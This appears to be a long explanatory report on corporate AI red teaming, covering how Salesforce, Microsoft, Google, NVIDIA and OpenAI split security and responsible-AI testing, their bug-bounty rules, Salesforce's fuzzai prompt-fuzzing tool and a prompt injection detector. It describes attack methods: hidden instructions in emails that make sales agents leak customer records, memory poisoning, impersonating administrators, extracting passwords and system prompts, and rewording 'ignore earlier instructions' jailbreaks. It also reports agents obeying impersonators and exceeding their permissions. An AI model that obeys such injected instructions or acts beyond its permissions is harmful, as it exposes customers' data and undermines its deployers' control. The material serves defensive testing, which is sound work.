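In 2026 Salesforce was hiring for an Adversarial AI & Research Team, which appears to be the same group under a new name. The job posting *Adversarial AI & Research Engineer* (2026) asks for at least six years' experience in offensive security but only one year of testing AI. Salesforce evidently thinks it is easier to teach a security engineer about AI than to teach an AI specialist offensive security. The posting lists the company's ethics staff among the team's partners, but the qualifications are all technical. Microsoft's AI Red Team, by contrast,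 includes a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist, according to CSO Online.

Salesforce listed ExploitAI's targets in its 2025 filing to the G7 scheme but gave little more than their names, so the examples below are invented and based on the sales agent.

| Target | What a tester might try |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Get the agent to open a record for someone who has no right to see it |
| Manipulation of goals and instructions | Use a customer's email to change the agent's task from selling software to collecting other customers' details |
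| Memory and context | Plant a false statement, such as a promise of a discount, that the agent relies on weeks later |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Get the sales agent to pass a harmful instruction to a billing agent, which trusts it because it came from a colleague |
| Supply chain | Tamper with a model, data set or piece of software before Salesforce builds it into the product |

The list also includes knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material an agent consults, and resource exhaustion, in which an attacker gives the system so much work that it becomes slow or expensive to run. Another target is language models' tendency to make things up, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

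Salesforce notes in the same filing that AI systems often change their behaviour instead of simply failing, so its security testers assess a range of responses. They look for bias as well as jailbreaks and access to forbidden data. A security engineer who saw the reply to Ruth would therefore have reason to report the remark about her budget along with the leaked contract.

By September 2026 Salesforce was putting more emphasis on what agents can do with their tools. Its *Senior Offensive AI Security Researcher* (2026) lists tool abuse and excessive agency among the threats to study, alongside indirect prompt injection and data extraction. An agent has excessive agency when it can do more than its job requires. If the sales agent only needs to read contracts, for example, it shouldn't be able to change them. Besides attacking the products, the researcher would contribute to the Generative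 AI Security Standard, which sets the company's security rules for them.

Another group at Salesforce uses AI to carry out attacks. Salesforce's *Lead / Senior Offensive Security Engineer (Offsec AI Team)* (2026) describes an automation team that directs advanced models to test websites, cloud systems and other software continuously. The company wants the automated system to exploit weaknesses and combine them. People check the work at set points, which is important because a careless attack could damage the system under test.

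### The AI red teams at Google and NVIDIA

Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that Google's AI Red Team begins an exercise by inventing an attacker with certain abilities and a goal. The attacker might be a criminal, a foreign government or a malicious employee. The testers then work out what that attacker would do. Sometimes the easiest way to reach an AI system is through an ordinary computer inside the company, in which case Google's traditional red team may break in first so that the AI specialists can attack the system.

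Google has a separate Trust and Safety team that red-teams for abusive content, and the AI Red Team uses its results. This arrangement is closer to Salesforce's than to Microsoft's, where the AI Red Team tests for harmful content itself. Microsoft also keeps its traditional red team separate from its AI Red Team.

Google has also automated some of its testing. Its AI research laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), built a system that constantly attacks the company's Gemini models, partly because searching for weaknesses by hand was too slow. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, Fabian (2026) recommends that red teams build attacking agents, because he expects criminals to use agents that can finish a break-in before a human analyst has read the first alert. A company can find out whether its defences are fast enough only by testing them against equally fast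 attacks. Fabian's recommendation rests on a prediction, and he admits that there is little firm information yet about what real attackers are building.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, has an AI Red Team that had assessed dozens of applications by October 2025. NVIDIA named three main problems:

- Applications ran code written by a language model without isolating it from the rest of the system.
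- Applications that looked up documents for users had the wrong permissions, so people could see documents they shouldn't or plant text for the model to read.
- Applications displayed links or images that could carry private data to an attacker's server.

The team then spent six months in 2026 testing agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the agents the team managed to exploit usually had the same faults. They answered people who should not have had access, ran almost any command, connected freely to outside computers, or kept passwords and access keys where the model could read them. Most of these faults were familiar to security engineers in the 1990s, but an attacker can now exploit them just by asking the agent. NVIDIA's testers often told an agent that they were administrators or were fixing a bug, and it did as they asked.

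The developers' most common defence was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. The testers routinely got past both. Restrictions outside the model worked much better, though one alone was not always enough. For example, blocking an agent's connections to outside computers slowed the testers, but they could often still get it to reveal its passwords in the chat window.

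NVIDIA has also tried using AI to find such weaknesses. *A Safety and Security Framework* (2025) describes tests in which AI models attacked the company's AI-Q Research Assistant in an isolated environment, under human supervision, and found new risks. Automated attacks can uncover more prompts that make an agent misbehave, but NVIDIA advises limiting the damage a successful attack can do. For the sales agent, that would mean setting up the database so that it never releases Mr Dunn's contract for an email to Ruth, however persuasive the request.

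## Which team should own which risk

If engineers set up the database to withhold Mr Dunn's contract, the sales agent can't leak it to Ruth. The agent could still tell her that it had assumed she was an assistant with no budget. Some team has to own that problem too, which means judging how serious it is, getting someone to fix it and checking that the fix works.

One way to divide such problems is to ask who set off the failure and what it damaged.

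| | Security impact | Responsible AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A hidden instruction in an email makes an agent leak customer records | A jailbreak gets a model to write hateful text |
| Ordinary user | An agent shows one lead's data to another lead, though nobody attacked it | A typo draws a biased answer; a coding assistant writes a program that uses gender to predict purchases |

### Five hard cases

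The hidden instruction is the easiest risk to assign. The offensive security team should own it, because the damage is stolen data and the fix is to change what the agent has permission to open and send. The team doesn't need expertise in fairness to recognize that sending one customer's records to a stranger is harmful.

The ethical-use office should own the risk that a typo leads to an unfair answer. Suppose a salesperson asks about "Acme Kinc", and the assistant finds no such company and invents a description of the owner based on an ethnic stereotype. A security tester might never try this because an attacker gains nothing by it, although fuzzing software could produce thousands of misspelled names. The office would judge whether the answer was unfair. The fix might be ordinary product work, such as having the assistant ask whether the user meant Acme Inc.

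The jailbreak is harder to assign because it uses a security technique to produce hateful text, which is not a security problem in itself. In 2024 guidance, Microsoft argued that staff should rate the severity of a jailbreak's consequences rather than the jailbreak itself. Hateful text that only the jailbreaker sees does limited damage. The incident is more serious if the jailbreak makes an agent send the text to customers, and it is also a security incident if the jailbreak gives access to their records. The ethical-use office should therefore own the risk of hateful text, with help from security staff who know how people get past guardrails.

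Bias in generated code is easy to miss. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a program that predicts which customers will buy running shoes, and the assistant writes one that uses each customer's gender. The program works, leaks no data and would pass a security scan, but it will apply the same assumption about gender to everyone whose record it processes, possibly for years. The ethical-use office should own this risk, and it needs someone who can read code. Salesforce evidently recognised this need when it had outside testers try to make its developer tool write biased programs.

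Salesforce's AI Acceptable Use Policy prohibits customers from predicting someone's gender, but this program already has the gender and uses it to predict something else. Using that prediction to choose which shoes to advertise may be harmless, but using it to decide who gets a discount is much harder to defend.

If an agent shows one lead's data to another, the security team should own the problem even if nobody attacked the agent, because a competitor could deliberately get any data that a customer can see by accident. OpenAI (2026) takes this approach in its bounty rules, which send reports of access to data beyond a user's permissions to the security programme instead of the safety one. The privacy office would also need to know, since the company may have to notify the people whose data it disclosed.

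In all five cases, the type of damage determines which team owns the risk. Whether there was an attacker still affects how testers look for a failure and how seriously they take it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker deliberately extracts the same content.

The email to Ruth belongs in both columns, so a tester who found it should file two reports. Otherwise, the security team might fix the leak and close the case without anyone examining the insult.

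Some cases could go in either column. In its 2024 guidance, Microsoft listed manipulating a loan or hiring system as a responsible AI risk, but a security engineer might reasonably call it fraud. It also listed generating ransomware under safety and security, though that could equally be called dangerous output. A company that uses the table still needs someone to settle such disputes.

### What counts as a security bug

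Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws must decide which reports to pay for, so their rules show how they distinguish security bugs from other bad behaviour.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) explained that inserting text into a prompt was not a vulnerability in itself. The text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Even then, Microsoft excluded cases in which only the attacker saw the manipulated reply, and asked researchers to report these through the product's feedback channel, like other non-security bugs. It assigned a higher severity if other users saw the reply or if the reply affected decisions about them.

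Microsoft now covers security flaws and harmful content in one document but handles them differently. In the version available in June 2026, Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if an attacker can use it to take another user's data without the victim doing anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click on something. Since the sales agent reads incoming email by itself, a hidden instruction that made it leak customer records would probably be rated critical.

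Microsoft has no such scale for harmful content. It lists 11 categories, including hate speech, self-harm and fairness, which covers biased outcomes and worse service for particular groups. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the product. Microsoft says this is its position "at this stage", so it may add severity ratings later. For now, an engineer who sorts problems by severity would know where to rank the leaked contract but not the remark about Ruth's budget.

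The same division affects payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, offers $250 to $30,000 for qualifying security flaws. It typically pays nothing for content issues or for prompt injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Researchers can now report harmful content through the same portal as security flaws by marking it "AI derived harm", whereas in December 2024 Microsoft directed reports of offensive chat replies to a separate page.

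Microsoft has also removed system prompt extraction from its list of security flaws. In 2023 the list included ways of extracting these prompts, which are the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. The line between security and other problems therefore depends partly on what a company has decided it can tolerate.

Google launched a separate bounty programme for AI in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intended). But the programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, so a prompt injection that leaked customer records would probably qualify because of the leak.

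Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, say that people should report harmful content through the feedback button in each Google product. The button records details such as the model version and conversation context, which Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a good practical reason to use the button, though users also send unrelated complaints through it.

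Google had given other reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a year after it first offered rewards for flaws in generative AI in October 2023. It said that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

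These are mainly reasons why it is awkward to pay for jailbreak reports, but Google acknowledges that jailbreaks do real damage. Bug hunters had repeatedly asked Google to include jailbreaks in its bug bounty program, and the company planned to give selected researchers grants to study them.

OpenAI takes reports through two public programmes, one for security and, since March 2026, one for safety. Staff from both assess the reports and can pass them to each other. The safety programme covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent and make it leak information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes on particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

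| Company | A jailbreak that produces offensive text only the attacker sees | A hidden instruction that leaks another user's data |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Content issue, reported through the security portal with no bounty | Security flaw, rated critical or important |
| Google | Reported through product feedback with no bounty | Probably eligible as a data leak, for up to $15,000 |
| OpenAI | Excluded from the public safety bounty | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time |

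OpenAI and Microsoft classify nearly the same attack differently. OpenAI's 50% threshold keeps its staff from spending time on failures they can't reproduce, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. A hidden instruction that works far less than half the time can still leak a record if the attacker sends enough emails.

Bounty rules are an imperfect guide to how a company should divide its own work, because they only govern what outsiders can earn. Employees can test for anything their managers consider important. For example, Microsoft's AI Red Team regularly looks for hateful output that an outside researcher would not be paid for reporting.

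### Separate teams that meet on a product

Google and Salesforce both keep security and harmful content in separate teams, though Salesforce's two have come together to test particular products. The argument for this arrangement has three premises:

1. Breaking into a database and recognising a demeaning remark require different training.
2. In a combined team, the work that is easier to score and reward will crowd out the rest.
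3. Few enough products carry both kinds of risk that the teams can meet on those and otherwise work apart.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since few people with years of experience in offensive security have also studied discrimination. The second is plausible, particularly where security bugs have severity ratings and content problems do not. It is easier for a manager to report that the team found four critical flaws this quarter than to report that the product was less condescending.

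The third premise is the weakest. An agent that can read customer records and write to strangers carries both kinds of risk, and Salesforce is trying to sell such agents to as many businesses as possible. As these agents become a larger share of its products, the teams will either have to meet more often or approve more products after only one kind of test. Someone also has to decide whether a product needs both teams before either has examined it closely.

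### One red team for both

Microsoft combined the two kinds of testing. As Ray reports, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads its AI Red Team, wanted "a universal, one-stop-shop look at all the risks" before a product reached customers. His case can be set out like this:

1. A single conversation can cause both a security impact and a responsible AI harm.
2. Testers who look for only one will tend to overlook or ignore the other.
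3. A single team can bring together enough expertise to recognise both.

The email to Ruth is an example of the first premise. The second seems likely, though a company could reduce the problem by training each team to pass on what it notices. The third is expensive to satisfy. When Ray wrote about the team in 2024, its members spoke 17 languages between them and played characters ranging from a teenager pulling a prank to a known adversary stealing data, but they still needed outside experts for subjects such as medicine.

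At Microsoft, this combined team shares the work with other groups. The Office of Responsible AI works with it to define categories of harm, in line with the company's Responsible AI Standard. The red team then looks for failures. According to Ray, it sends its findings to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how serious a threat each problem might be, and other groups then address it. Bullwinkel and colleagues specify that product teams develop the safeguards.

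The measurement stage is mostly automated. In its 2025 filing to the G7 scheme, Microsoft describes using one AI model to play an adversarial user and hold many conversations with the product. Another model judges each conversation, following instructions written by human experts. Staff compare some of its judgements with human ones and revise the instructions if needed. They then calculate how often the product fails, which helps them choose safeguards and check whether those safeguards work.

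Suppose the red team found the sales agent's reply to Ruth. The measurement team might generate 5,000 enquiries from customers with different first names and find that the agent makes assumptions about the customer's job in 100 of them, or 2%. The product team would change the agent, and the measurement team would run the enquiries again. The leaked contract would need much less testing, since one repeatable leak is reason enough to fix the permissions.

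Each hand-over can lose information. For example, a judging model instructed to flag insults about a person's sex might pass an email that says "I assumed you were an assistant", because the sentence contains no insulting word. The measured failure rate would then be close to zero. A red team member who had read the whole email would know why it was offensive, which is one reason to have people check the automated judgements.

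### An ethics office with its own attackers

Salesforce has two teams, but it also employs people inside the ethics office to attack products. Salesforce's *Technical AI Ethicist / AI Red Teamer*, an undated job advertisement that has since closed, asks for an ethicist with an "adversarial mindset". The argument for hiring such a person runs as follows:

1. The office that writes the rules on harm is best placed to recognise when a product breaks them.
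2. To find out whether a product breaks them, someone has to make it fail, and that often takes an attacker's skills.
3. An office that borrows testers from another team has to wait for them, and may get the tests that interest the other team most.

Salesforce wanted an ethicist to look for technical vulnerabilities as well as bias, toxicity and inaccuracy, and to work with the security team. The ethicist would design manual and automated attacks, label test data, write reports and teach other teams to test their own products. The ethicist would also help build guardrails and software that detects abuse.

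In the advertisement, Salesforce asked for a degree in computer science, engineering, human-computer interaction or a related field, and experience with databases and suspicious activity in computer systems. It also wanted experience in responsible AI, but didn't ask for a background in law, sociology or languages. Apart from its title, the post looks rather like a security job. The first premise therefore depends on the ethicist's colleagues in the office, who would have to explain what the rules mean and help interpret the results.

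One advantage is that testers can choose methods to suit the harm. Salesforce describes unstructured sessions, in which people attack whatever they like, and structured ones, in which they focus on one category at a time, such as political bias, or play a particular character. A structured session can produce enough examples of the same failure to help retrain the model, a process the company calls "unlearning". A security tester, by contrast, might reasonably move on after finding one way to get a biased answer.

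The main drawback is duplicated work. Salesforce says in its G7 filing that its security team's AI tests also address bias and jailbreaks, so two groups may spend time on the same failures. Some overlap is useful because people with different habits will try different things, but it becomes harmful if each group assumes the other is handling a problem. An ethicist who finds that the sales agent can open the wrong customer's record should have to report it to the security team, even if the ethicist knows how to fix it.

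### A test of gender bias in an image generator

The argument for a single red team depends on whether people with security backgrounds can judge social harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation that offers some evidence. The company's AI Red Team tested a program that creates images from written descriptions. The testers wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the resulting images by hand.

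The design is sensible, and a security engineer could easily have come up with it. The testers didn't need an attack, because an ordinary user might type such a prompt. Repeating the prompt helped them distinguish a pattern from a single odd image. They published four images made from a prompt about a secretary standing while talking to a seated boss, but they didn't publish the totals, so a reader can't tell how biased the generator was.

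Suppose 45 of the 50 secretaries were women. If the images are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 79% to 96%, so the generator depicts secretaries as women far more often than as men. This doesn't show what the share should be. If nine in ten secretaries in the user's country are women, someone could defend the images as realistic. Someone else could object that using them in a job advertisement would discourage men from applying and reinforce the idea that women take notes while men run the meeting.

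More images would narrow the range but wouldn't settle that argument. Someone has to decide whether the generator should reflect the present workforce, show equal numbers or vary the people to suit the user's needs. The labels also depend on judgement, since the testers had to infer gender from the appearance of generated people.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that responsible AI harms are widespread but hard to measure. When a prompt produces a harmful response, testers may not know how often it will do so, why it happened or which other prompts would have the same effect. They may also disagree about whether the response is harmful, so they need a detailed policy to judge it by. Sending the prompt 50 times helps show how often the harm occurs but does little to answer the other questions. Security vulnerabilities, by contrast, are usually repeatable, explainable and fairly easy to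 rate.

The operation therefore supports a limited version of the claim. People with security training can find a social harm and collect useful evidence about it if someone has told them what to look for, but they can't determine from the evidence alone what would be acceptable. The operation is also an imperfect test, because Microsoft's red team had already recruited people from outside security by the time Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote about it.

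### Whether security framing leaves harms out

Some social scientists worry that security specialists' assumptions will lead a company to count something as harm only if it resembles a security bug. Gillespie and colleagues, who compared red teaming with content moderation, want computer scientists and social scientists to work together to study the values behind red teaming.

Microsoft's 2023 bounty rules show how that could happen. They excluded manipulated replies that only the attacker saw. That makes sense when someone spends an hour getting a chatbot to write abuse and then reads it, but not when a salesperson mistypes a company's name and gets a racist answer. The salesperson is also the only person who sees the reply, but did not attack the system and is harmed by the answer.

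Security teams also prefer failures they can reproduce. Some harms, such as offering women the starter package more often than men, appear only across many conversations, so a tester would have no single message to report. Some harms also have no simple fix. OpenAI may reward reports outside its listed categories if there is a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If an employee thinks an agent shouldn't sort immigration tips at all, the only step they can suggest is to stop selling it for that purpose.

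Microsoft's red team can reasonably reply that its method for describing failures includes ordinary users, and that Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most AI safety research assumes an attacker and overlooks accidents. They also reject the idea that better engineering alone can make AI safe.

The security team now also tests how a chatbot's replies could harm its users. Testers have held long conversations with a chatbot while pretending to be someone who had lost a loved one or was thinking about self-harm. The team has been developing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible effects on the user by severity.

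Cultural differences are harder to test for. The red team tested Phi-3.5, one of Microsoft's models, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Its developers had done the later stage of training, which includes safety, only in English, but the model's refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This is encouraging for anyone worried that users could get around guardrails by switching languages. But it shows only that the model refused similar things in each language, and people in different countries may disagree about what it should refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers will need to redefine harms for different political and cultural settings.

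There is also a practical argument for treating harms somewhat like security bugs. Security teams are used to recording how to repeat a failure, assigning it to someone and checking the repair. Ethics staff had no comparable methods when Metcalf and colleagues interviewed them in 2019. A report that an agent made assumptions about seniority in 100 of 5,000 emails, with a named engineer responsible for reducing that number, is harder to put off than a complaint that the agent is condescending to women.

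The reply is more convincing about how testers look for harm than about what happens to their findings. Microsoft's own testers look for fairness problems, but its rules for outside reports still give those problems no severity rating. No red team, whatever its members' backgrounds, could have found the problem that Salesforce employees raised in 2018, because the problem was the company's choice of customer.

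## How Salesforce's two teams tested an AI assistant together

The product that Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use and its Offensive Security team assessed together in 2024 was Copilot, the forerunner of Agentforce and an assistant for people who work with customer records. (Microsoft uses the name Copilot for products of its own.)

The testers tried to get past the assistant's guardrails and make it give an offensive, irrelevant or incorrect reply. They concentrated on direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the manipulative instruction straight into the product. The assessment therefore provides little information about indirect injection, which became a bigger concern once Salesforce was selling agents that answer strangers' emails.

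Salesforce says the guardrails were both internal and external to the model and acted at various points between the user's question and the reply, but it doesn't list them. They may have resembled the ones it describes for the current Agentforce. Salesforce says Agentforce has fixed policies that users can't override and a system prompt that defines the agent's role. It also has tools that detect when a conversation strays from the agent's purpose, check for injected instructions, and score the model's replies for toxic language.

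Having several guardrails makes an attack harder, but when the assistant refuses a request, a tester may not know which guardrail worked or whether the others would have failed.

### Rewording an attack without changing what it asks for

Suppose the assistant's developers have told it to discuss only sales, and a tester checks whether it will give out a pancake recipe. The recipe is a harmless stand-in for hateful text or anything else the assistant should refuse. The tester might tell the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, or ask it to play a chef. If the assistant refuses, the tester learns only that it refused that wording. Another user might phrase the same trick differently and get the recipe.

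The tester therefore needs many versions of each attack, all of which must still ask for a recipe. If a rewrite turns the request into a question about a restaurant that buys the company's software, the assistant should answer it, and the tester learns nothing about the guardrail. Salesforce's testers wanted software that would apply well-known injection methods to their prompts without changing their meaning.

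A member of the Offensive Security team who specialised in writing fuzzing programs, or fuzzers, noticed that a fuzzer could probably do the job. Salesforce does not name this person, but the description fits Ben Risher, the leader of ExploitAI. Salesforce says he has contributed code to LibAFL, a library for building fuzzers.

Changing prompts in this way is fairly similar to fuzzing software. Someone fuzzing a photo viewer might take a valid image file, change a few bytes and open the result, then repeat this thousands of times. If the changes are too large, the viewer rejects the file and the fuzzer never reaches the code where the faults are. The changed file has to stay close enough to a valid image, just as the changed prompt has to remain a request for a recipe.

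Failures are often harder to recognise in a language model than in ordinary software. A faulty photo viewer often crashes, which is hard to miss. A language model that fails usually returns a fluent paragraph, and someone has to read it and decide whether it is acceptable. Such decisions are a large part of an ethics office's work, so the office had more to contribute here than it would have to an ordinary fuzzing project.

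The testers looked for earlier work and found *FuzzLLM*, a paper published a few months earlier, which used fuzzing to discover jailbreaks. Encouraged by its results, they designed their own library, fuzzai (pronounced "fuzz-ay-eye"), about two months before Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024. Offensive Security led the work, with major contributions from the ethics office. Fuzzai is for internal use only, so outsiders can't run it or check how well it works.

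### How fuzzai works

Fuzzai consists of separate parts that a team can combine in different ways. The table shows what each would do in the pancake test.

| Part | What it does | In the pancake test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Connects fuzzai to a language model and handles the settings that the model needs | Sends prompts to the assistant |
| Mutator | Rewrites a text by a chosen method while keeping a similar meaning | Turns one request for a recipe into 15 |
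| Validator | Checks that a mutator has produced something usable | Throws out a rewrite that no longer asks for a recipe |
| Judge | Classifies a text | Decides whether the assistant's reply contains a recipe |
| Label | Defines the possible classifications and errors, and how to measure them | "Recipe", "no recipe" or "rewrite failed" |
| Message | Holds text in a standard form for sending to an outside system | Carries one reworded request |
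| Record | Stores messages together with their labels and any errors | Keeps the request, the reply and the verdict |
| Pipeline | Runs the other parts in order | Takes a file of requests and returns a file of results |

Mutators and judges are usually language models, so fuzzai mostly uses some models to attack and grade the one being tested. A judge can also be a simple set of rules when that is enough.

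According to Salesforce, a mutator can fail in three main ways. Its own guardrails may make it refuse to write an attack. The jailbreak in the text may work on the mutator instead of the product under test. The mutator may also carry out the request instead of rewording it, so a tester who wanted a new way to ask for pancakes gets a list of ingredients. The validator, a judge adapted for this purpose, checks for these failures before they distort the results.

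A mutator is probably most likely to refuse the nastiest prompts, so the remaining variants may be milder than the tester's original prompts. If refusals eliminate all 15 versions of an attack, a person should write some by hand.

Salesforce's sample code shows a pipeline for testing bias. One mutator introduces bias into the prompts and another paraphrases them. The pipeline sends the resulting prompts to the model under test, and a bias detector judges the replies. Teams can also use the mutators and validators alone to produce training data, or the judges alone to classify replies they already have.

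This testing requires software that can connect to the product. In October 2024 Salesforce pointed out that most products under development only let testers type prompts on a screen, which is impractical for hundreds of prompts. Its responsible AI team recommends designing products so that test software can connect to them directly. The team also recommends giving each test prompt a unique identifier and letting many people read the stored prompts but few change them, so that testers can repeat exactly the same test after a fix. Salesforce admits that it sometimes falls short of this and improvises test data.

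### Which parts need an attacker and which need an ethicist

Salesforce says who led the work on fuzzai but doesn't explain how the two teams divided it. The division below is an inference from what each part has to do.

The mutators require the most security skill, because someone has to know which injection methods work, how they combine and which new ones are worth adding. The connections to models and the pipeline are ordinary software engineering, which either team could do.

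The judges and labels depend on the kind of failure being tested for. A security engineer can define what counts as revealing another customer's contract, but the ethics office should define what counts as a reply that demeans women, because the judge will repeat any mistake in the definition thousands of times.

Validators need both ethics and security skills. Suppose the ethics office writes the prompt "Draft an email to Dr Sarah Dunn" to see whether the assistant treats women differently, and a mutator shortens it to "Draft an email to Dr Dunn". A security engineer checking for broken prompts would have no reason to reject the variant, because it makes the same request. But it no longer tests for gender bias without the first name.

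Salesforce's other guidance supports giving the ethics staff this role. The responsible AI team advises testers to agree on definitions with the product team and engineers before evaluating anything, and to write a glossary of words that people use differently. To test for toxicity, for example, they need to agree on what it means in that product. The responsible AI team also advises setting thresholds so that two people rating the same reply are more likely to agree.

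Even the pancake test needs this. If the assistant replies, "I can't help with recipes, though most people start with flour, eggs and milk," one tester might count that as a refusal and another as a recipe. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety*, an account of a staff hackathon in which the two teams also worked together, calls such replies "circular refusals" because the model declines and then answers.

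### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

The numbers in this example are invented. The testers write 20 requests, called seeds, each using a different trick to get a pancake recipe. Fuzzai's mutators produce 15 versions of each seed, or 300 variants in total. The validator rejects 60 and sends the other 240 to the assistant. The assistant gives a recipe in 12 cases, so the true failure rate is 12/240, or 5%.

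The testers don't know this yet, because they haven't read the replies. They rely on a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. That sounds like a good judge. It produces:

- 0.90 × 12 = 10.8 correct flags
- 0.05 × 228 = 11.4 false flags

The judge therefore raises about 22 flags, about half of them false. Good answers outnumber failures 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good answers produces many false flags. For example, the judge might wrongly flag a reply that says "I can't give you a pancake recipe", or one about a real customer called the Pancake House.

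If the testers sent all 22 flagged replies to the developers as bugs, the developers would find nothing wrong with about half of them and might start to ignore the rest. The testers would also report a failure rate of about 9% instead of 5%. Reading 22 short replies takes a few minutes, so a person should check each one before anyone files a bug.

The judge probably missed one failure, which would be among the 218 replies it passed, so checking only the replies it flagged wouldn't find it. A person who read 50 of the passed replies at random would have only about a 23% chance of finding it. It would be better to read the replies to other versions of any attack that has already worked, since those are more likely to contain another failure.

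The judge's mistakes also distort comparisons. If the developers improve the guardrail and the same 240 variants now produce only 2 recipes, the judge will raise about 14 flags, 12 of them false. Flags will have fallen by just over a third, while failures will have fallen by five-sixths. A manager who saw only the flags might conclude that the repair hadn't worked very well.

Testers can correct for this if they know how often the judge errs. The formula is:

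true failure rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of failures caught − false positive rate)

In the first test this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is correct. But the testers can learn the judge's error rates only by comparing its answers with people's labels for a sample of replies, so they need human review even when the test is too large for anyone to read all the flags. If the sample is small, the corrected figure will be rather uncertain.

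The reviewers should also check which seeds produced the failures. If all 12 recipes came from versions of the request to play a chef, the assistant has one weakness, which the developers may be able to fix quickly. If they came from 12 different tricks, the guardrail is weak in general. Either way, ordinary users would probably get recipes much less than 5% of the time.

### Nearly 60 findings

Salesforce reports that assessments with fuzzai led to nearly 60 findings across eight of its technologies. The targets included Copilot, the Agentforce Sales Development Representative, a coding assistant called Agentforce for Developers, and versions of the company's xGen language models that it had adapted for particular uses. The product teams received all the findings and sorted them by importance.

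The nearly 60 findings that product teams took in and sorted are good evidence that the tool was useful, and better evidence than a claim about how many thousand prompts it can send. Salesforce also says that its testers wrote inputs to suit each product, then used mutators to vary the language and add different risks. Tailoring the inputs matters because a generic list of jailbreaks would miss problems specific to, say, an agent that offers discounts.

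The total is still hard to interpret. Salesforce doesn't say how it counts a finding, so 12 pancake recipes produced by the same trick could be one finding or 12. It also doesn't say how serious the findings were, how many the developers fixed, or how many a person would have found without fuzzai. Nor does it say how many came from Copilot, or how many were security impacts and how many were responsible AI harms. Without that last breakdown, readers can't tell whether the ethics office and the security team found things together that each would have missed alone.

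### The detector that fuzzai helped to train

The teams also used fuzzai to improve a guardrail, a prompt injection detector that Salesforce's AI Research team was building. The detector estimates the probability that a user's message is an attack, so that the software can intervene before the message reaches an agent.

According to Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection*, AI Research drew up a list of attack types with the security, product and ethics teams. The types include role-playing with malicious intent, attempts to make the model reveal its hidden instructions, and strings of seemingly random characters that get past safety training. The ethics office advised the people who labelled the training examples, and lawyers checked that the company could use the data.

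Public collections had too few examples of some types, so the researchers used fuzzai's mutators to make more. They trained the detector, attacked it with fuzzai, studied what it missed and trained it again. Salesforce reports that after a few rounds, recall had risen by 27% and balanced accuracy by 15%, and the false positive rate had fallen to a third of the previous model's.

Recall is the share of real injections that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless messages that the detector correctly lets through:

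balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

Researchers use balanced accuracy because ordinary accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 is an injection, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because it catches none of the attacks.

Recall rose while false positives fell, which is encouraging because it means the detector got better at distinguishing attacks from harmless messages, at least on Salesforce's tests. Lowering the probability threshold for flagging a message would also have caught more attacks, but it would have flagged more harmless messages too.

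Salesforce doesn't publish the starting values or say whether "27%" means percentage points or a proportion of the old figure, so very different detectors could fit the published improvements. The table shows three invented detectors that do, allowing for rounding.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (proportional increases) | 77% to 98% | 7% to 2.3% | 85% to 98% |
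| B (proportional increases) | 23% to 29% | 15% to 5% | 54% to 62% |
| C (percentage points) | 60% to 87% | 4.5% to 1.5% | 78% to 93% |

Detector A misses one injection in 50 and would be excellent. Detector B misses seven in ten, and it is hard to believe that Salesforce would have thought it worth announcing. But the published figures don't rule it out, so a customer can't use them to estimate how many attacks will get through.

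Salesforce doesn't describe the mixture of messages in the test, which matters because a detector will score better on well-known jailbreaks than on new ones. It also used fuzzai both to create training examples and to run the tests. If the same mutators generated both, the detector may have learned to recognise their style, and it would do worse against a human attacker who writes differently. AI Research says it tests on a variety of data and compares the detector with other companies' products, which would help to reveal this problem, but it gives no scores.

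Even a good detector raises many false alarms in use. Suppose detector C reads 100,000 messages, of which 100 are injections. It catches 87 of them but also flags about 1,500 harmless messages, or about 17 for every attack it catches. If the software blocks everything the detector flags, about 1,500 people with ordinary questions will get no answer. The arithmetic is the same as in the pancake test, but with rarer failures.

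### Testing with pictures that nobody has to see

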